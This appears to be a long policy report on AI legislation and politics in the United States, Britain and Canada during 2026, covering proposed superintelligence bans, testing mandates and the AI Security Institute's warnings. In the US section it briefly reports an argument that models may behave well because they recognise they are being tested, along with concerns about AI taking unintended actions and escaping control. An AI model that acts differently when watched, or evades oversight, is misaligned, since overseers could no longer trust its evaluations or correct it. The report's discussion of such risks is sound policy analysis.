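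Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said on 13 September that lawmakers needed to "begin to act urgently". He wanted decisive action to slow AI development and cited the companies' own statements, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). He named no bill. House Democrats were to discuss AI two days later as a high priority. Former president Barack Obama was privately urging the party to put AI near the top of its agenda and wrote publicly that voluntary standards from a handful of companies would not be enough.

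Early in September, before Amodei's essay, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Sanders is an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so the bill had support on the left of the party. Jeffries, who had asked only for a slower pace, had not endorsed it.

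Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a bipartisan select committee with the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan later proposed a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress set up in 1946. All three proposals start with gathering information, which is reasonable for legislators who cannot see inside the companies, but it also lets them postpone choosing between slowing development and letting it continue.

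The companies' support made some people on the left more suspicious. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) noted how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money and suggested that finances, not safety, might be the real reason for wanting to slow down. They asked why Congress should panic when the government could apply existing laws. Their article is commentary in *The American Prospect*, a progressive magazine, not a lawmaker's position, but Basu also describes congressional Democrats as generally sceptical of the laboratories, even while the warnings frightened them. Wimbish and Dayen share Sacks's suspicion but want more enforcement.

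In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX. They asked the companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had taken actions its designers did not intend. As members of the minority, the Democrats could not force the companies to answer.

In late November, further warnings brought more senators into the argument. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that recent breakthroughs had raised doubts about whether the companies could safely release their next models. Some thought engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted their employers to stop training new models. Mills (2026) collected the Democrats' reactions in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted safeguards and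 independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Sanders again called for a pause.

Maryland Governor Wes Moore, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, also set out plans for regulating AI. Mills leaves open whether fear of losing control of AI will become a defining issue in the next Democratic presidential primary. If it does, the party will have a stronger reason to adopt a common policy, which it had not done by early December.

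### Three bills

In response to the warnings, Sanders and Casar propose stopping a kind of development, Thune and Klobuchar propose requiring companies to look for danger, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan propose letting the government step in when danger is close. Trahan is now revising the third proposal (Trahan, 2026). The table sets out what would trigger each proposal, what companies would have to do, who would enforce it and what would happen to those who didn't comply.

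| | Sanders and Casar | Thune and Klobuchar | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | FRONTIER Act, Trahan's planned revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Building superintelligence or continuing advanced AI development | Catastrophic risks from a company's AI | Being one of the largest developers; for a suspension, an imminent catastrophic risk | As before, and a developer's failure to reduce catastrophic risk adequately |
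| Duty | Do not build the first; pause the second | Test for the risks and report them | Meet federal safety and transparency requirements | As before, plus access for embedded evaluators and reports of near misses |
| Enforcer | Presumably federal prosecutors, since the penalty is prison | Basu names none | Commerce secretary | The government; Trahan does not name an official |
| Penalty or sanction | Up to 20 years in prison | Basu names none | Suspension of development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days | Orders to correct specific faults, or a pause |

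The Sanders and Casar bill is the only one that applies before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Its supporters can defend this with Selsam's argument. If models behave well because they recognise a test, a good result proves little, and the safe course is to stop before building something people cannot test. The bill also threatens prison, which is much harder for a rich company to treat as a business cost than a fine.

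The bill has two major problems. Its reach depends on how it defines superintelligence and advanced AI, and because companies improve their models in many small steps, it would be hard to say which step breaks the law. It would also bind only people within reach of American courts, so Trump's argument about China applies. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in AI governance, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for an industry-wide slowdown or pause. Congress could create one by statute, but it would have to design it from scratch.

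Thune and Klobuchar ask for much less. Companies already test their most powerful models, and three states require them to publish reports, so a federal requirement would be easy to adopt and hard to call an attack on American industry. But a report, like the voluntary tests, does not stop a release. Its effect would depend largely on who receives it and what that person is allowed to do.

The FRONTIER Act supplies that power by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model. This is a considerable safeguard against a reckless company. But the president can fire the secretary, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax is unlikely to want the power used. The safeguard also depends on officials recognising the risk in time to act.

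Trahan's revision is meant to bring that moment forward. In her article of 1 December, she wrote that the updated bill would address newer risks, including recursive self-improvement. Evaluators with embedded access could watch a company's research as it happens instead of waiting for a finished model. Near-miss reports would cover events that could have been disastrous but were not, much like pilots' reports of dangerous errors that did not end in a crash. The government could then order a particular fault corrected, which would give it an option between doing nothing and stopping the whole model.

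The new access requirement resembles what Amodei and Altman promised in September, except that a company could no longer withdraw the access. This makes it the proposal most likely to attract Democrats who trust testing and companies that have already accepted the principle. It would not satisfy Sanders or those who think the companies should have no role in shaping the rules. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may also grow close to the people whose work they judge.

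### The midterms and the plans for January

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, and they take control when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Rogers, the Republican who had asked for a slowdown, lost the Michigan race to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who had campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. Both candidates wanted more caution on AI than Trump did.

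Trahan read the results as support for rules on AI. She pointed to more than 40 local measures on data centres in ten states, nearly all of which ended in limits on building. Those votes are better evidence of voters' views on electricity, water and land than of their views on catastrophic risk, because a voter may object to a data centre next door without having an opinion on who should test the models that run in it.

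The party's first plans are similarly mixed. According to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, Democrats were preparing bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced systems and companies' liability for harm. Chuck Schumer of New York, the likely Senate majority leader, named consumers' energy costs among his priorities. Trahan's office planned bills on evaluating AI against safety standards and holding companies accountable for harmful actions by their AI. Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House science committee, wanted "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Casar wanted AI executives to testify under oath.

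Of these plans, only the bill that Casar shares with Sanders would directly order companies to slow down. Independent testing could delay a release, and liability might make a company more careful, but both leave the pace of research mostly to the companies. Even so, technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI and partly because they doubted that the industry's huge spending would pay off.

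Two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, joined Moran in launching a bipartisan House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on the safety and security of advanced AI. Whitesides rejected what he called a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. The caucus is informal and cannot pass legislation, but it gives Democrats a Republican partner who has already backed a safety bill.

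In the first days of December, Senator Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A senator's emergency declaration has no legal effect, unlike a president's, which can unlock special powers.

### "It might be too super"

Trump still opposed mandatory rules immediately after the election. On 6 November he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but gave no details. During the campaign he had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

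On 4 December he sounded more cautious than in September, when he had dismissed the whole subject. Explaining why he preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", he said, "It's not artificial, it's super," then added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful". This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because it was a passing comment in a remark about vocabulary and he proposed no rule, test or limit.

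It is unclear which systems the president meant, since his September order also gave the name "Super Intelligence" to quite simple programs. The companies' executives use the word for something far more capable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Even if the president agreed with Wang, his broader use of the term would make that agreement hard to act on.

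Trump has fiercely defended the new name and called people who still use the old one "the enemy". Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". On 1 December, Lieu guaranteed that the next Congress would also use that term and would reserve "SI" for frontier models that are close to or have reached "the high bar of super intelligence".

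The administration has created a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and published guidance for companies on complying with the law. The guidance suggests that officials see some need for companies to control their use of AI, but it does not limit frontier development.

### What a veto leaves possible

Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. The Republicans who spoke to MS NOW would help, but they would find it much harder to vote against a president of their own party than to say that a risk is real. Tillis, the most outspoken of them, leaves the Senate in January. Democrats will need Republicans even before a bill reaches Trump, since most bills require 60 votes in the Senate. A ban or a compulsory pause therefore has little chance of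 passing.

A narrower measure might succeed as part of a larger bill. Ed Mills, who follows policy for the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to insert AI regulation into bills that Congress must pass each year. Trump would then have to choose between accepting the regulation and blocking, for instance, the annual defence bill. Republicans tried the same method in 2025, when they sought to use the defence bill to stop states from regulating AI. Trump could still veto the bill, as he did in December 2020, though Congress overrode that veto with many Republican votes.

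Democrats could also offer Trump the federal preemption of state AI laws that he wants in exchange for evaluation, incident reports and a limited power to suspend a model. But they would be giving up state laws already in force for a federal law that Trump's officials would enforce.

Congress can investigate AI companies without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call executives to testify and subpoena documents, powers they could use to all but compel answers to Lofgren's unanswered questions. The Senate can create a select committee like Gallego's by its own resolution, and the two chambers can set up a joint committee without sending the president a bill. Sworn testimony could not stop a company from training its next model, but it could reveal far more than the voluntary disclosures have if the companies' employees are as worried as Axios reported.

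A serious accident might make a law more likely. Mills thought that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition and that investors underestimated the chance of a law. The outages that hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations in November caused alarm for a while, but Clayton said an investigation had found no cyberattack, and Vance said the government saw no crisis coming. Basu had written in September that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable until early 2029, whoever won Congress. That still looks right for a slowdown imposed by law, but it is probably too pessimistic for a requirement to test models and report accidents, because Thune, Hawley and Obernolte had each put their names to one before the election.

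## Britain, September to December 2026: a proposed ban and the government's answer

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Labour had won power two years earlier promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it had still not published a bill. In September his government refused to support a ban on superintelligence, and his AI minister soon added that Britain had effectively banned it already. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it. By then the government was treating loss of control as urgent, but it was still asking AI companies to cooperate voluntarily.

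### A seat at the Cabinet table

Burnham gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table. Until then, the technology secretary, who also had a department to run, had brought AI issues to the Cabinet. Narayan could now argue his case directly to the ministers responsible for finance, policing and defence, but the promotion gave him no new power over companies.

In the second week of September, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation had put the risk of extinction in the news, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the threat from AI at Prime Minister's Questions, according to a Sky News story republished by Radio Royal. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". He said that Narayan's promotion had raised the level of discussion inside government, and suggested that members on all sides of the House could join that discussion.

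### A bill to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial ...", according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Sobel belongs to Mainstream, a soft-left Labour group closely allied to Prime Minister Burnham.

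The words "deployment and operation" matter as much as "development". The leading American companies train their models mostly outside Britain, so a ban on development alone would leave them free to sell a superintelligent system to British customers. Development is also hard to assign to one country. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, can design a system there and train it in a data centre abroad.

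What such a ban covers depends on how it defines superintelligence, as with the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in the United States. If the definition is based on ability, a company may not know that a system qualifies until it has built and tested it. A limit on computing power is easier to check beforehand, but engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount. The problem is most serious if breaking the ban is a criminal offence, because a court would have to decide whether the defendant could have known that the ban covered the system.

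In a letter dated 11 September and published by ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They wanted "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a threat to national and international security.

Stan reports that the signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party (SNP), among others. They included:

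- John McDonnell, a Labour MP on the left of the party;
- Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister who had already argued for a prohibition in the Lords in January;
- Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland;
- Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service;
- the broadcaster Floella Benjamin.

Fifteen of the signatories had been government ministers, so the letter had support from people who know how government operates. But a signature commits only the person who signs. Sobel told Sky News that about 50 colleagues supported the bill, in a House of 650.

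Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for Friday 13 November. The Commons sets Fridays aside for backbenchers' bills, but time is short, and a single MP can usually stop a bill that has not been debated by the end of the sitting. Ten Minute Rule bills therefore seldom become law without help from ministers, and the government had already told reporters that Sobel's bill was not the right approach.

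### The claim that Britain had already banned it

Narayan gave his reasons at Labour's autumn conference (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said that Britain did not have the energy or data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

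The point about infrastructure is mostly fair. A ban on building something that nobody in the country can build would have little immediate effect at home. But it would do little economic harm, so Narayan could not easily add the usual objection that strict rules drive away investment. The shortage of data centres is also temporary, and the government wants to end it.

His point about copyright is much weaker. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training a model on other people's work is lawful if the developer has a licence, and a very rich company can afford licences. A developer without one risks a civil claim from the owners of the material, but has probably not committed a crime.

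It also does little about training abroad. Breese describes a case in which Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training the model, but dropped this part of the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A superintelligent system trained in Texas would raise the same difficulty, whereas Sobel's bill would have prohibited operating it in Britain.

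A better argument for refusing is that Britain cannot solve the problem alone. The bill's supporters largely accept this, which is why they also asked for an international agreement. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a new treaty to regulate AI development. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether to act first at home or abroad. Sobel's supporters thought a national ban would give Britain a clear negotiating position, while the government preferred to begin with other countries and avoid committing itself at home. Burnham told the same conference that he would put AI "centre stage" during the G20 presidency and work towards a new global code.

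Select committees meanwhile wanted a different kind of law. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of statutory oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). It thought existing legislation could not manage the risks, which contradicted ministers' long-held view that existing regulators could deal with most AI.

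### Anthropic's models and the White House

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was supposed to inform ministers while they postponed legislation, but in September it lost access to some of the models it most needed to see. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. Ruberry (2026) also says in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company declined to submit its latest model.

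By 25 September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

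The hold was brief. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a *Telegraph* report that the White House had changed its mind. The next day, Narayan said that the institute would keep its pre-release access to frontier models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

Ministers had long defended voluntary testing by saying that it worked. In May, for example, Narayan had answered calls for a law by telling MPs that AISI had examined an earlier Mythos model before its release. The events of September showed that a company could skip the test and release the model anyway, and that a foreign government could ask it to do so. Narayan's assurance in October restored the access but left it voluntary.

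A law requiring companies to submit their models would deal with the first problem better than the second. Parliament could ban companies from offering untested models in Britain, and most would probably comply to keep their British customers. But in June the US Commerce Department had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to one of its models. If the US government did the same with a model that AISI was waiting to test, the company could obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain. That might be acceptable for safety, but AISI could not study the model and British defenders could not use it.

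### The other parties

The Greens made the most detailed new proposal by a party in September. According to the Sky News story, their five-point plan included:

1. a worldwide body to oversee and regulate AI development, set up with other countries;
2. a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's intervention;
3. public funding for AI that serves the public good;
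4. protections for workers that keep important decisions in human hands;
5. a plan to build British AI infrastructure and end the country's reliance on American technology.

The party's science and technology group was already working on the plan, and brought the announcement forward because of the warnings about extinction. Only the worldwide body deals with frontier AI in general. The plan did not include a ban on superintelligence or a pause, and its fourth point concerns automated decisions at work, not systems that escape human control. Sian Berry, the Green MP leading on the plan, asked for "strong regulation of AI" with safeguards and democratic accountability. The party did not explain how it would pay for the infrastructure.

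The Greens also had to reconcile this infrastructure with their recent call to stop approving new data centres because of the energy and water the centres use. Britain could use existing sites, but if it wants to stop depending on American computing power, it will probably need more of its own.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, agreed that AI needed regulation but called the plan "a hodge-podge of buzzwords and meaningless phrases". She asked what the regulation was supposed to do, giving protecting copyright and requiring security assessments as examples. Her criticism was justified in September, though her own party's government had not answered the question either.

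The Liberal Democrats had gone further than the Greens on frontier models, at least through their spokespeople. Victoria Collins had asked for a bill in December 2025, and Lord Clement-Jones had supported a prohibition in January. Davey, the party's leader, also pressed the government on the subject with a question to the prime minister in September. But neither his question nor the Liberal Democrat signatures on the September letter committed the party to a ban.

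The Conservatives, led by Kemi Badenoch, were publicly divided. Lord Markham had opposed a moratorium from their front bench in January, while Goldsmith and the other Conservatives who signed the letter wanted Britain to prohibit superintelligence. Markham's speech better reflects the party's position, but he gave it before the escapes, resignations and refusals of the following months.

The letter is more informative about the SNP than the party's last manifesto. The SNP does not take seats in the Lords, so its signatories must be MPs. They asked for much more than the party's 2024 programme did, but signing the letter did not change that programme.

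Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, made no pledge on AI in 2024, but its MP Ben Lake has since become one of the most active members on the subject. In October he planned to use a Commons debate to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We owe it to future generations to act while we still can." MPs had already discussed AI safety at length in December 2025, so this was not the first such debate, but Lake's demands were more specific than most.

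Reform UK did not mention AI in its 2024 manifesto. Stan does not name it among the parties of the letter's signatories, though the list is incomplete. Neither fact establishes Reform's 2026 position on loss of control over AI.

Labour MPs' views varied almost as widely as those of the parties. Will Stone, a former soldier, told Sky News that AI could strengthen the country's armed forces and protect jobs in defence and technology. He also supported regulation and a cautious approach, which put him between Sobel and the ministers who saw no need for a bill.

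### Narayan at Imperial College

Narayan spoke about the risks more seriously on 12 October at Imperial College London. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he said that recent warnings from AI companies and their employees deserved to be taken "extremely seriously". He wanted machines that left human beings in charge, and he called the safety of the British public a non-negotiable priority. He also said that people were crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", although he had claimed shortly before that Britain had effectively banned it.

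Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government had told the Lords almost exactly the same thing in February, though the promise sounds like a change from his conference remarks. He did not name a law that had become necessary, and instead mentioned past decisions, including bans on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent and on social media for children under 16. Both bans deal with real harms, but neither limits what a frontier developer may build.

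Narayan's main historical comparison was with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate, which began with four people. He concluded that a government needs institutions with expert staff as well as laws, and presented AISI's more than 100 technical specialists as the modern equivalent.

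The comparison supports his critics at least as well. Britain already had factory laws when it created the inspectors in 1833, and an act of Parliament gave them the right to enter mills. AISI has far more expertise than they had, but it has no law to enforce and, as Anthropic had shown a month earlier, no right of entry.

Narayan's strongest argument was that Britain could not protect itself as "an isolated island", because developers increasingly publish capable models openly. He said AISI would help other countries agree on technical standards, and that afternoon it would publish a first list of areas where it wanted progress. This began the programme that Burnham announced seven weeks later.

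### The institute's letter of 29 November

On Friday 27 November attackers hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits. The department took services offline as a precaution. On Monday Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, that the speed and nature of the attack showed the attackers had used AI tools. Regular payments continued, and investigators had found no evidence of stolen personal data, but people could not make or update claims online.

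He had spent part of the weekend on a different danger, AI. On Saturday he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On Sunday he received a four-page letter from Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, and he published it on Monday. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the most important passages.

De Zoete and Burnikell began by noting that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without people. They wrote that safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence" the techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that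 "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

In the last step of their argument, they warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If so, a government that waits for proof will probably act too late. A sceptic could reply that the same reasoning could justify strict measures against almost any imagined danger. But they had some evidence when they asked Burnham to act, because METR had found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work.

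Burnham made the letter sound slightly more definite than it was. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, the institute had written that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Burnham adds those words himself after reading the passage aloud. His comment is a fair reading of the trend.

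He also combined the danger of misuse, as in the attack on the DWP, with that of loss of control, the main subject of the institute's letter. Better passwords, faster repairs and backup systems help against misuse but do little about loss of control. Burnham supported his warning by pointing out that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase is worrying, though some of it may come from better detection or a greater willingness to report. It also doesn't show how close AI is to improving itself without people.

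Even so, Burnham's position had moved a long way. When Rishi Sunak founded the institute in 2023, he described loss of control as the most unlikely and extreme case. Burnham, who praised Sunak for founding it, now presented loss of control as a possible result of the current course. In September, his government answered Sobel by pointing to its work on testing and standards. By the end of November, the head of its testing body was warning that existing safety methods might not be enough.

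### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

Burnham asked other countries to accept that people must always keep control of AI systems. He set out four principles, or guardrails, for a future agreement:

- Control: AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
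- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI for good: AI benefits the public, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham told MPs in committee that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a detail missing from the four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's press release, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). This is close to what Amodei proposed in September and to what Lori Trahan wants to put into American law. Burnham also said that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors. Taken seriously, that would be hard to reconcile with letting anyone download a model's weights, but he did not say whether he wanted to restrict the practice.

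If de Zoete and Burnikell are right that nobody can show that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, then no developer can promise that people will stay in control of such a system. A government that applied the principle of human control literally would therefore have to stop developers from building one, which is more or less what Sobel proposed. Burnham avoided this conclusion because none of his guardrails specifies what happens when a developer fails to meet it. He did not call for a slowdown, a pause or a ban.

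Burnham wanted the G20 to adopt the principles in a "Manchester Compact", named after the city where Britain will host the leaders' summit in November 2027. AISI was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States would hand over the presidency. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The G20 has an advantage over a national law because both the United States and China belong to it. But its agreements require consensus and bind companies only if governments turn them into laws. Donald Trump opposed mandatory rules, which may be why Burnham used the word "guardrails" and told the committee that it was Trump's phrase.

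The timetable is harder to defend, because De Zoete and Burnikell had warned that progress "could now move extremely quickly" and the summit was almost a year away. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) wrote that Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

### What binds companies and what asks them

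Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he would chair. It will make it easier to settle disputes between departments that want growth from AI and those that worry about its dangers. Of his announcements, only the cyber security rules would impose new legal duties on businesses, and Parliament had not yet passed them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it means for frontier AI companies |
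|---|---|---|
| Testing by AISI | In operation | Voluntary; a company can decline |
| Four guardrails | Proposed to other governments | A request to be transparent and accept independent checks |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for the G20 in 2027 | No duties unless governments make laws to carry it out |
| International standards from AISI | Due before the Miami meeting | Material for discussion |
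| AI Cabinet committee | Announced | No duties; it coordinates ministers |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government promises to pass it | Security duties for data centres, but none on training or releasing models among those Burnham's office listed |

The cyber bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. All of these organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face higher fines for neglecting their duties. After an attack on one of its own departments, the government promised only an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover government services.

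The new money also appears to be mainly for defence. The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office did not break down the £500 million by purpose, so the amount for research on keeping AI under human control is unknown.

Earlier ministers had relied on requests partly because they feared that strict rules would drive American AI companies away, but that reason had become weaker. Burnham told the committee that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. If he reported them correctly, a modest legal duty to report incidents or accept evaluators would be unlikely to make the companies leave. They might still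 object to the details once they saw the text, even if they had welcomed regulation in private.

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose select committee had published a report on AI safety a fortnight earlier, questioned Burnham on this point. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he welcomed the four principles and said they echoed his committee's recommendations. He reminded Burnham of Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence and asked whether the laboratories would follow the principles. Burnham answered that his statement had come out of his conversations with the laboratories, AISI and other leaders. His answer did not include a promise from any company to follow the principles.

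Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chairs the Liaison Committee, called the announcement very significant. Sobel was also there, as the chair of another committee. By 4 December, when PoliticsHome published *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026), the announcement had not produced a simple contest between government and opposition. Ministers had begun to give the public practical advice. On 2 December Narayan suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyber-attacks, and the government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan a week later.

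## Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canada, Australia and New Zealand mostly use frontier models built by American companies. Canada has one well-known developer, Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, while Australia and New Zealand have none. Governments in Canada and Australia proposed binding rules for AI but failed to pass them or dropped them, and both countries founded institutes that drew on the British one. New Zealand's government neither proposed binding rules nor founded an institute, and at the 2026 election the larger parties argued about whether the country needed an office to coordinate AI policy.

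### Canada's AI and Data Act

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. It was part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess whether the systems could cause harm or produce biased results, reduce those risks, check that the measures worked and publish a plain description of each system. A minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. For the worst offences, courts could have fined a company up to $25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

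The act defined harm as something that happens to an individual, such as injury, damage to property or economic loss. That definition suits a faulty medical tool or a hiring program that rejects women. A catastrophe also injures individuals, so the act would not have excluded one, but it was plainly written with smaller harms in mind. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed the kinds of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models. With those changes the act would have covered frontier developers that did business in Canada.

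Conservatives objected that the government had written the bill before ChatGPT was released and was asking MPs to approve it without its most important definitions, which ministers would settle later by regulation. This objection was well founded, because the original text did not even define "high-impact". The New Democrats' industry critic, Brian Masse, wanted the House to deal with AI separately from privacy, and the Speaker allowed separate votes on the two at second reading. Neither objection was an argument against regulating AI.

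Opposition outside Parliament was just as broad. In March 2024, OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (2024) brought together civil liberties groups, academics and Jim Balsillie, former co-head of the company that made the BlackBerry. One professor signed only "reluctantly", citing a flawed committee process and complaints from the Assembly of First Nations about consultation. That October, an opposition MP named civil society groups, academics and businesses as critics of the bill in a speech recorded on openparliament.ca (2024).

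A Commons committee had spent months on the privacy half of the bill and had not reached the other half, the AI and Data Act, when Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ended every unfinished bill, so the Act lapsed without being voted down. Canada was left with a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced generative AI.

### A research institute without a law

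The Canadian AI Safety Institute survived because it did not depend on the bill. Champagne first expressed interest in founding one at the Bletchley summit, in an interview with the Canadian business news outlet The Logic. The institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That is about C$10 million a year, slightly less than the small American office receives. Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* listed the institute and the "proposed" AI and Data Act as parts of one programme, but the Act lapsed two months later.

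It is less a testing laboratory than a way of paying for research. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers who face questions in Parliament, explains the structure. An office in the federal innovation department coordinates policy and deals with other countries. Research runs in two streams:

- Independent researchers in Canada and abroad propose their own projects on AI safety. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, manages this stream with $27 million of federal money.
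- The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, carries out projects that serve the government's priorities.

This design made good use of Canada's AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto are two of the founders of modern AI, and both warn that it could endanger humanity. Researchers who choose their own questions are also harder for a minister to steer. But a grant programme cannot test a new model in the few weeks before its release. At the launch, a senior official told The Logic that the institute's mandate included testing models, but that the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to seek access before release.

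The official reasons for the institute were partly economic. CIFAR argued that doubts about safety were stopping many Canadian businesses from adopting AI and so making them less competitive. In a 2026 briefing, the Government of Canada similarly called safety critical to public trust.

### Carney and Solomon

Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and won an election the following month. In May he made Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, Canada's first AI minister. In one of his first speeches, Solomon said the country had put too much weight on warnings and regulation. He planned narrower laws on privacy and data instead of bringing back the AI and Data Act.

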